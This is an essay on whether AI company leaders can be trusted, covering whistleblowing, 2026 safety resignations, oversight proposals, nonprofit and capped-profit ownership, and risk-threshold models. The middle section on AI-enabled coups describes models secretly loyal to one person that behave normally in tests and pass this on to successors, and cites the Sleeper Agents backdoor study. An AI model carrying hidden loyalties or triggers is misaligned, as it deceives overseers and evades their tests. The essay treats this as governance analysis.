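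An AI company could recover from a bad chief executive, as an ordinary company can, if the mistake is reversible. But if the company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or thieves steal them, nobody can get them back. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that irreversible decisions can be controlled only if someone can intervene beforehand.

### What the insiders concluded

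Some AI company leaders have agreed with much of this. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, an interviewer asked Altman why the public should trust him. He said it shouldn't, and that "no one person should be trusted here." He added that the board could fire him and that this was important. In November 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions. "No one," he said, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making them. Both men went on making them, which is not hypocritical, because a person can hold power and think that others should be able to check it. Still, anyone who argues for simply trusting these leaders is claiming more than the leaders themselves once did.

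Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself. Their experience had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024). They wanted governments to build effective rules immediately and independently of the AI companies. They were writing about a single company, and both had left its board in late 2023 (Anderson, 2024, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*), so they were the losing side in a bitter dispute. Still, they had held the formal power to remove a chief executive, and they concluded that a board was not enough.

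Nine days after their article, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. Their argument was more about access to information than about motives. They argued that the companies knew a great deal about their models' dangers but had only weak obligations to tell governments about them. Without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold a company to account, but broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of these risks involved nothing illegal.

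The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that trade secrets need protection. California has since given some protection to employees of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks. But all of these measures depend on an employee noticing a problem and being willing to risk a career to report it, so they are a weak substitute for inspectors whose job is to look for problems.

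The resignations of autumn 2026 show how much an employee can achieve this way. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company commented immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it prioritises safety over speed where the two conflict.

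Anthropic's people then largely conceded the point. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). His essay calling for a slowdown promised outside evaluators permanent access, and Altman said he would match that promise.

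Coxon disclosed no secret incident. His resignation added only the judgement of someone who had seen both companies from inside, and thousands of his colleagues stayed. The replies are better evidence for outside accountability than the resignation. If a chief executive sincerely agrees that the industry is moving too fast and the company keeps moving anyway, more sincerity won't solve the problem.

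David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems after each release and then improving its safeguards. He thought this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He called for the kind of rigour that people expect of nuclear power stations. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

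Robinson's diagnosis poses a problem for both sides. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and a law can't make people careful. But nuclear operators, who work under a licence that a regulator can withdraw, did not develop their culture through good intentions alone.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the 2024 letter, went further in *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*, urging safety-minded staff to quit. It is hard to judge whether they should. If Coxon and Robinson are right, careful employees lend their reputations to companies they cannot steer, and by leaving they warn the public. But the employees most likely to object to a bad release are also the most likely to take Bengio's advice, and the chief executive will hear fewer objections after they leave. That is a reason to want them to stay if internal dissent works,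 and if it doesn't, the case is stronger for a check that doesn't depend on who works at the company.

### When a leader no longer needs the staff

Employees can resign, leak information or refuse orders, and a chief executive needs their work, so they restrain him even when no law does. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask what happens if that need disappears. They think AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The people best placed to try would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

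Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and civil servants who will turn up for work. Because these people can refuse, power is always spread out to some degree. An AI workforce could take over their jobs and obey a single person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, since the ruler could replace the strikers.

A leader might not have to give orders openly, because he could train a model to be secretly loyal to him while it behaves normally in tests. If that model did the company's research, it could build the loyalty into its successor, and each generation could pass it on until an army or a ministry was using a model loyal to him. Experiments give some support to the first step. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as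 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a loyalty can persist through several generations of models, and the scenario depends most on that step.

Exclusive access makes both dangers worse. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company could pull far ahead, and its chief executive could reserve the newest system for himself, citing security. He would then have better strategic advice and better hacking tools than anyone trying to watch him, and no human colleagues would know enough to raise the alarm.

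If this is even roughly right, the case for trusting a leader on a concentrated path weakens when it matters most. A large lead removes the rivals and staff who would restrain a bad leader, even though it is also supposed to let a good leader be careful.

Readers of the summary on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One was that preventing human coups could do harm, because a coup might prevent an AI takeover, in which the AI itself seizes power. Suppose that a coup would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value, and that an AI takeover would destroy all of it and is 30 per cent likely. A coup that prevented the takeover would then destroy 10 per cent of the future's value but avoid an expected loss of 30 per cent. The reply was that a plotter has to rely on his AI without human supervisors, because most humans would oppose him. If the AI still hands him power, it was probably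 obedient, so an AI takeover was already unlikely. If the chance of one was only 3 per cent, the coup would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 3 per cent.

Another reader worried that a president who fears an AI coup might respond to the argument by installing his own allies to supervise the companies and calling it a precaution. Davidson and colleagues would rather have powerful people agree on strong safeguards early, while nobody yet knows who would benefit from a coup. They rely partly on government oversight because no company leader can remove it alone. But they also count heads of state among the people who might attempt a coup, so oversight controlled by one politician would not satisfy them. They concede that a determined leader might dismantle many safeguards on the way to power.

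A third suggestion was to train AI systems to refuse to help with any coup, whoever gives the order. This would reduce the reliance on anyone's character. But somebody has to decide which values the model gets, and outsiders have to be able to check that the company did not add a hidden exception.

### Three questions and what counts as an answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues tried to turn the demand for accountability into something that a company could satisfy or visibly fail to satisfy. They want every company that builds these systems, and everyone who funds, regulates or uses them, to answer three questions in public:

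1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to stop a decision, and who is held responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they think it is wrong?
3. What is the plan for the point at which AI develops new AI too quickly for people to review it?

Companies are good at sounding responsive, so the paper sets a standard for their answers. An answer must name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement takes effect, and include a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop mechanism that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or admit that neither has happened.

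OpenAI would get partial credit on the first question. Its framework gives the decision to the chief executive or his designate, which falls slightly short of naming a person, and it doesn't require the company to publish how many decisions its advisory group changed. But OpenAI did pause training in August 2026, so its internal stop works when management wants it to. The pause gives no evidence on the more important question of whether the stop works against management's wishes.

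For the third question, the paper proposes that companies publish two durations for every generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review that the team had defined in advance. If a generation takes four months to build and six to review, and one team does the reviews in turn, then after two years the company has built six generations and the team has reviewed three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work review debt. They want the company to commit beforehand to what reviewers must finish before the next big step. They don't claim that a review must be quicker than training, and a fast review can be a bad one.

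For now, the proposal calls only for publication, because one company can do it alone without slowing down. A contract giving an outsider the power to order a stop would come later, followed by a law. Starting with publication makes the proposal easy to begin but limits what it achieves, since a company could answer all three questions candidly and remain unaccountable to anyone. The paper acknowledges that existing theory explains the shape of its measures but does not prove that they will work. It also discloses that three of its authors develop tools for reviewing decisions.

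### Whom the public trusts

If legitimacy depends partly on the consent of the people who bear the risk, their opinions matter. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Yet 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, compared with 21 per cent who worried more that it would go too far. Pew put the same questions to 1,013 AI experts, and more than half of them also had little or no confidence in both the companies and the government.

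Other polls had similar results. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter rules, and 82 per cent said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In spring 2025, Gallup asked just over 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose to keep the rules, and 9 per cent chose faster development.

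Public opinion outside the United States is relevant to deciding which outsiders AI companies should answer to. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. American models will also affect people abroad, many of whom would not regard an American regulator as accountable to them.

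All these polls predate the breaches and resignations of 2026. They also asked about companies and executives in general, so someone who distrusts the industry might still trust one leader. And a majority opinion doesn't settle what would be safest. But the answers undermine the claim that the public has tacitly accepted the present arrangement. Most people seem to want an outside check even though they don't expect it to work very well, which is reasonable for someone who trusts neither the companies nor whoever would check them.

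### Does accountability only move the power?

Critics of regulation say that an outside check gives the same power to a regulator, which can then decide which models exist and needs oversight of its own. In September 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the companies' calls for oversight as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage. He and the investor Bill Gurley warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would preserve their lead. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, also quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei sincere but noted that his proposals "would be good for his business".

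The organisations that might check AI companies also have ties to them. Many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and some accept free use of the models for their analysis. Olson reports that sceptics point to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Anthropic has suggested as an evaluator. An evaluator who hopes to work with a company again is not fully independent of it, however honest they are. Toner and McCauley were responding to the same danger when they demanded that lawmakers act independently of the companies.

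An agency that can block a release cannot build or command a model, while a chief executive who decides alone can do all three. Part of the charge rests on treating these powers as alike. The agency's power resembles that of the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an official's act but could not govern. Officials can still abuse a veto, and even an honest official may harm patients by blocking a model that would have helped to find a drug. So a veto needs limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose short emergency stops that only an independent body can extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published reason for every override.

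Another way to avoid giving one new body all the control is to use several. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in *On private governance* that private institutions could share the work without replacing the state, some in complementary roles and some competing for the same one. Competition is risky if companies choose their own examiner, because they will be tempted to pick a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. Konwinski would use a well-funded public research commons to let more people build AI as well as check it, so that scientists outside the companies could find mistakes themselves. That would give the public more independent experts, but they still couldn't stop a release.

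None of this ends the regress. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that "there is no last checker, only the next one". Constitutional government works despite this because each checker doesn't need a more trustworthy one above it. An agency can stop a company, the company can take the agency to court, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislature. Each of them is fallible, and each has to answer to someone it didn't choose. The arrangement fails when one person controls several of these bodies.

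## The case for building the check into ownership

Some founders and lawyers would rather change what an AI company's owners want than rely on agencies, courts and legislatures to constrain the company from outside. If nobody in control of the company could get rich from a reckless release, the public would depend less on the chief executive's character and on regulators' vigilance. Partly for this reason, OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and Anthropic gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to choose directors.

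The theory is older than either company. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that some buyers prefer nonprofits because they can't judge what they have bought. Someone who pays a relief organisation to feed a family abroad will never meet the family, so a profit-seeking company could deliver half the food and keep the rest of the money without the buyer finding out. Hansmann called this contract failure. A nonprofit cannot pay its surplus to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating and the buyer has more reason to trust them.

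AI safety looks like a good candidate for this remedy. Customers can judge the code a chatbot writes, but they can't tell whether its maker properly tested how much it could help someone build biological weapons.

### Why a selfish founder might choose a nonprofit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, supplied a formal model, which Hansmann had lacked. In it, even a selfish founder may give up the right to take profits. The founder chooses between an ordinary company and a nonprofit, sells a product, and only then decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality, so the founder can't make a binding promise about it.

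Buyers pay a price P = z − m(q\* − q̂), where q\* is the ideal quality, q̂ is the quality they expect, z is what they would pay for the ideal, and m is how much less they pay for each point by which expected quality falls short. Quality q costs c(q) to produce. Each point that q falls below q\* also makes the founder worse off by b, through lost reputation or a bad conscience. The founder of an ordinary company keeps the surplus, P − c(q), as cash. The founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on perks such as better offices and longer holidays, and values each dollar of these at d, which is less than a dollar.

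The buyer pays before the founder chooses the quality. A for-profit founder improves the product until another point of quality would cost more than b. A nonprofit founder gives up perquisites worth only d for each extra dollar he spends on quality, so he continues until another point would cost more than b/d. Because b/d is larger than b, the nonprofit delivers higher quality. Buyers can predict this, so they pay the nonprofit more.

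In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, parents would pay a nursery 30 for a place of the ideal quality, 5, and 6 less for each point below that. Providing quality q costs q²/2. Each missing point troubles the founder's conscience or hurts his reputation as much as losing 2 in cash would, and he values a dollar of perquisites at 50 cents. Raising quality from 2 to 3 costs 2.5, so a for-profit founder won't do it to avoid a loss he values at 2. A nonprofit founder will, because the 2.5 would otherwise go to perquisites worth only 1.25 to him, and he keeps raising quality until it reaches 4.

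| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 2 | 4 |
| Price parents pay | 12 | 24 |
| Cost of providing it | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 10 | 16 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | 10 | 8 |
| Cost to conscience or reputation | 6 | 2 |
| Founder's net benefit | 4 | 6 |

The selfish founder does better by committing to run a nonprofit, but only if he can't undo the commitment later. If he could collect the nonprofit's price of 24 and then convert to an ordinary company, he would deliver quality 2, keep 22 in cash and end up with 16 instead of 6. Parents who expected this would not pay 24. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the commitment therefore depends on rules that stop a founder from taking the profits through a conversion.

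In the model, the structure also depends on the founder's integrity, or at least on his fear for his reputation. If b is zero, both founders deliver the lowest possible quality, because neither loses anything by cutting corners. A nonprofit structure makes a modest conscience more effective, but it can't give a founder a conscience he lacks.

Another difficulty is that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, as Glaeser and Shleifer conclude. Suppose an ideal place were worth 40 to parents instead of 30. A for-profit founder would end up with 14 and a nonprofit founder with 11, so a founder would choose to run the company for profit. For AI, this means the pressure to abandon the nonprofit structure would grow along with the danger, since the models that earn the most are often the most capable.

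### When other people bear the risk

Parents pay more for a good nursery because their own children attend it. If they didn't care about quality, both nurseries could charge 30, and the for-profit founder would end up with 22, compared with the other founder's 9. AI customers are roughly like those indifferent parents when the danger falls on somebody else, so they have little reason to pay extra for safeguards.

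*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann in the *Michigan Law Review*, argued that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits but not why customers do. That distinction fits the AI case. OpenAI's early donors were paying for a public benefit, much like someone who pays to feed a family abroad. Staff can play a similar role, because a researcher with scarce skills who cares about safety may refuse to work for a company whose owners don't. Once a company relies on sales and investment instead of donations, much of this pressure disappears unless the staff maintain it.

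The evidence that nonprofits behave better is mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite Burton Weisbrod's finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm. They acknowledge that researchers comparing hospitals had trouble finding differences in quality. They suggest that what a court can't verify is also hard for an economist to measure. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

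*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It objects to comparing only what nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating, because each manager weighs his own gain against his own loss. A nonprofit manager gains less from cheating, but he may also lose less if customers leave, because the lost profits would never have been his. Glaeser and Shleifer's model leaves this out because it assumes that conscience and reputation weigh equally on nonprofit and for-profit founders.

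Reputation can also make the nonprofit form unnecessary. In *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, Vlassopoulos (2009) modeled founders and buyers who deal with each other repeatedly, and found that founders prefer for-profit status where they can sustain a reputation. In AI, reputation protects much less against a rare disaster than against everyday faults, because a company can have an excellent reputation until the disaster happens.

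### Limiting what investors can win

A company that needs billions of dollars can't raise it all from donors. In 2019 OpenAI tried a compromise by creating a profit-making arm whose investors could receive only a limited return. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times the money they put in. Anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which stayed in control. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. TechCrunch pointed out that on an investment of $10 million, the cap would apply only after the investor had received $1 billion.

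Whether such a cap discourages risk depends on how close the investor's return is to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone invested $10 million. The company must choose between a careful plan with a certain payoff and a hurried release that has a 50% chance of success and leaves the investor with nothing if it fails.

| | Careful plan | Hurried release, if it succeeds | Average from hurrying, no cap | Average from hurrying, 100-fold cap |
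|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the cap | $80 million | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Near the cap | $800 million | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $500 million |

Far below the cap, the investor prefers to hurry with or without it. Near the cap, the average reward for hurrying falls from $1.5 billion to $500 million, so the careful plan, which pays $800 million, becomes the better choice. A cap that looks far too generous when a company is young can therefore start to discourage hurrying once the company is very valuable, which is also when its models are likely to be more dangerous.

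But the money above the cap goes to the nonprofit. In the second case, a hurried release would send the nonprofit $2 billion from this one investment if it succeeded, and $1 billion on average, while the careful plan would send it nothing. A nonprofit board that measured its success by the size of its endowment would prefer the hurried release. The cap makes investors more cautious, but the nonprofit's directors still have to care more about the mission than about the money.

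Later investors had different caps, according to Fortune (2019). The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* says that OpenAI negotiated the limit with each investor, and quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that it was in "single digits now". A lower cap takes effect sooner. Investors evidently cared about the caps, since they later pressed OpenAI to remove them, although some critics had thought the original cap was too high to matter to anyone.

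In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the fullest legal analysis of these arrangements, Weiss doubts that caps reliably make investors more careful. In his example, two shareholders each own half of a start-up worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million by costing too much. An ordinary shareholder gains $2.5 million on average, so he supports it. A shareholder with a cap of $50 million gains nothing in the good case and loses $5 million in the bad one, so he opposes it.

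This side effect is real, but it applies only to precautions that earn back their cost. Precautions that protect only outsiders most need a defender, and an ordinary shareholder has no financial reason to support them.

Weiss's other objection is stronger. Many investors in AI don't depend on their shares for their reward. From January to mid-October 2023, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI start-ups. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 per cent put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cloud provider that invests in an AI company can also sell it computing power and build products on its models. A cap on the provider's shares doesn't limit either kind of income, and both may grow faster if the next model comes out sooner.

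### What a public benefit corporation permits and compels

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are now both public benefit corporations. This form lets directors openly pursue aims besides shareholder value, though it does not limit anyone's profit. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the founders of the classified-advertising site craigslist had used against a minority shareholder, eBay, partly because the founders had said they were protecting a community service rather than shareholder value. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly give such a reason.

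Weiss thinks this freedom adds little, because the directors of an ordinary company can already defend most safety spending as good for business in the long run. Venture capitalists also seldom sue founders, since a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. The extra protection matters most when a board wants to give up a great deal of money and can't plausibly promise that shareholders will ever get it back. That case is important for a frontier company, even if it is rare for start-ups in general.

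The form permits much more than it requires. The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give to each of the interests they balance. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies the law unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board could meet this test whether it spent 1 per cent of revenue on safety or 30 per cent. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but under the Delaware Code it can choose whether to publish that report and whether to seek outside certification.

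Only shareholders can enforce the balance. Section 367, as reproduced in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of shares. After a listing, $2 million would be enough, so many more people could sue. A safety charity could buy enough shares to sue, but it would still have to show that the directors' decision failed the lenient test, and Weiss knows of no reported attempt in Delaware to enforce the duty.

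This part of the law gives no rights to people injured by a model. Most of the shareholders who could sue over neglect would also profit from it. A named person with the power to block a release would be a much stronger check, and Weiss points out that an ordinary Delaware company can give someone that power through its charter or a contract with its shareholders. So a company's legal label is a poor guide to how safe its decisions are likely to be.

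### Foundation owners and founders with extra votes

Neither capped returns nor benefit corporations have a long record in dangerous industries. Northern Europe has a much older arrangement, the industrial foundation, which is a nonprofit with no owners that controls a business. Such foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied these companies with co-authors for three decades.

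In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with companies under other ownership. Foundations kept their stakes longer, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite this research for the figure that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, against about 10 per cent of others. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse financially than the rest, which is surprising if managers need profit-seeking owners to keep them efficient.

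These comparisons can't show that the foundations caused the difference. The companies that founders leave to foundations tend to be thriving already, and a thriving company is more likely to survive whoever owns it. Low turnover among managers may reflect patience, but it is worrying if the aim is to remove a chief executive who has become dangerous.

Foundations that own companies can act against a board. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about 77 per cent of the drug maker's votes, disagreed with the company's board over commercial performance, and the chair and six other directors agreed to leave. The dispute was not about patient safety. Drug regulators oversee that, and they must approve a medicine before Novo Nordisk can sell it. A public authority also supervises Denmark's industrial foundations. The best evidence for building the check into ownership therefore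 comes from companies that also face outside governance, so it doesn't show how they would behave without that governance.

Founders who hold extra votes are also free of pressure from short-term investors, but nothing obliges them to use that freedom for anyone else's benefit. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, matched American companies with two classes of shares to similar companies with one, and tracked their market value relative to their assets from 1980 onwards. At listing, investors valued the dual-class companies more highly on average. That premium then shrank, and became a discount between six and nine years after listing.

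Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explain why this might happen in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder's special vision is most valuable when the company is young. Later the market changes, and the founder ages or an heir takes over, but the extra votes remain. The founder can also sell most of his shares and keep control, so he bears less of the cost of his mistakes. Their leading example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while a court heard a dispute about his mental capacity. They propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend them.

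The discount is evidence against the assumption that a founder's judgement stays as good as it was when people first trusted it. It is not direct evidence about public safety, because share prices measure what a structure does for investors. An expiry date set for an ordinary company might be far too late for an AI company, whose products can change greatly in two years.

### Status, power and growth

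Removing the profit motive leaves a leader's other motives in place. In the nursery example, the founder valued a dollar of perquisites at 50 cents because longer holidays are a poor substitute for cash. The head of an AI lab may value a larger computer, a more famous model or a place in history almost as much as cash. If a dollar kept inside the organisation is worth 90 cents to him, the nonprofit delivers a quality of about 2.2, only slightly better than the ordinary company's 2. The rule against distributing profits therefore restrains a leader who wants personal wealth much more than one who wants to build superintelligence first.

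Nonprofits also lack some of the checks that shareholders provide. Glaeser, who had helped to explain the appeal of nonprofits, noted in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (2002) that their boards rarely answer to anyone outside, and that many nonprofits come to resemble workers' cooperatives, run largely for their staff. He thought competition in outside markets was the main restraint on this. But in AI, competition also tempts companies to hurry. State attorneys general can intervene, but Weiss cites research that describes their enforcement as weak and short of resources.

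Disinterested directors may also be worse at spotting danger than the people they oversee. Weiss distinguishes harm caused by conflicting interests from harm caused by honest mistakes. A trustee without shares reduces the first but may increase the second, since the founders have spent years working on the technology and the trustee learns about it mainly in meetings. How much this matters depends on the decision. Judging whether a model can escape its test environment takes technical knowledge, but a former diplomat or public-health official might be better than the founder at judging whether society can cope with its release.

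### The people who supply the money

Even a wise and selfless board needs someone to pay for the computers, and Weiss shows how an investor can use this against it. Suppose a product would be worth 5 units to society as it stands and 15 with a further safety feature. The investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless the board releases the product now. Directors who care only about society give in, even if they are completely honest, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the other 10. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature, they refuse, the company closes, and society loses the safe version.

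The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. An investor who has already put in billions would lose that money by closing the company, so the threat may be a bluff. Directors can also weaken the threat beforehand. If the charter forbids a release without the safety feature, and the directors can't change the charter, an investor gains nothing by threatening them. The nonprofit founder limits his own choices in the same way, but this works only if the rule is precise enough to apply to a model that nobody has built yet and the investor can't get the rule changed.

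Bargaining power matters here as much as legal design. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in 2021, when the median for such rounds was $11 million, and $580 million in its second, when the median was $23 million. Investors that eager will accept unusual terms. Weiss thinks most start-ups couldn't impose them. That is a good reason not to require such structures of every AI company, but a weak objection for the few at the frontier. Those few later need sums that only a handful of investors and cloud providers can supply, and these funders can make the next payment conditional on changes to the structure.

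## Do a chief executive's incentives match the public's?

An AI company's chief executive shares the public's interest in avoiding a disaster, but he may also make a fortune by taking risks. A disaster that killed everyone would kill him too, and a smaller one could ruin the company and end his career. An airline pilot shares the passengers' danger in the same way, but doesn't usually make a fortune by taking off in a storm. If chief executives' own incentives made them careful enough, nobody would need a nonprofit or a trust to restrain AI companies.

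### The same loss, a different gain

Suppose a person gains B if a new AI system succeeds and loses L if it causes a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p)B − pL to that person, which is more than nothing as long as p is below

B/(B + L).

In this example, L is 1 for everybody, so a chief executive fears death as much as anyone else does. A citizen who expects cheaper goods and better medicine might have a B of 0.1, and would accept a risk of up to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. A leader who expects enormous wealth or a place in history might have a B of 1, and would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent because he gains more if the gamble succeeds.

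A leader may also believe that a rival will build the system if he doesn't. If the rival would cause a disaster with probability r, his expected loss from holding back is rL, and the threshold rises to (B + rL)/(B + L). With r at 0.2, the leader would accept a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The citizen also has reason to accept more risk, about 27 per cent, which is three times the citizen's threshold without a rival.

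This version of the formula assumes that going ahead stops the rival. If the rival carries on, the leader's system adds a second danger to the first, and the thresholds fall back to 9 and 50 per cent. The formula also assumes that the citizen gains nothing if the rival succeeds. A citizen who would benefit equally from either company's system has no reason to accept a risk above the rival's 20 per cent.

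| What the rival does | Risk the citizen accepts | Risk the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 9% | 50% |
| Builds the system only if the leader holds back | 27% | 60% |
| Builds it whatever the leader does | 9% | 50% |
| Builds it only if the leader holds back, and the public would gain just as much from it | 20% | 60% |

The gap between 20 and 60 per cent in the last row exists only because the leader wants to be the one who wins, a motive much like enmity in the race model.

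The model shows that sharing the danger isn't enough to make two people want the same thing. It doesn't show that any chief executive would accept a 50 per cent risk, because the numbers are invented and nobody can measure B for a real person. A leader with a very pleasant life may feel he has more to lose than other people. If his L is 5, his threshold drops to 17 per cent. Caring about his children or strangers also raises L, though someone who cares about strangers may also expect AI to cure their diseases, which raises B.

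The argument also covers only disasters that would harm the leader. The companies' safety frameworks largely concern smaller ones, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, which would probably leave him unharmed. If he would gain 0.1 from a release without an accident and lose 0.02 in money and reputation if there was one, he would accept an accident risk of up to 83 per cent.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

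Economists have tried to find a better-founded figure than the citizen's invented 9 per cent. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and asked how long a society should keep using it.

Another year of using the AI raises what people can consume by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk that they lose their future. The trade is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. Americans' current choices about risk imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes annually. As people get richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to an extra dollar, so the ratio rises towards ten, at which point the society should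 stop using the AI.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra wealth loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they already are. The ratio then rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today. By then it would have taken a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however rich people become, and the society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the total risk is 2 per cent. If the AI's yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the society shouldn't switch it on in any of these cases, because the break-even ratio is then five and today's ratio is already six.

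Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and lets a successful AI lengthen lives as well. These are the largest risks of extinction that would be worth taking:

| How fast extra wealth loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, and people live twice as long | Unlimited wealth, lives no longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
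| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the bottom row, unlimited wealth justifies hardly any more extinction risk than ordinary fast growth does, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more money. But halving the yearly death rate, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, justifies an extinction risk of about one in four. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra wealth does, because they are the same kind of thing as the years extinction would take away.

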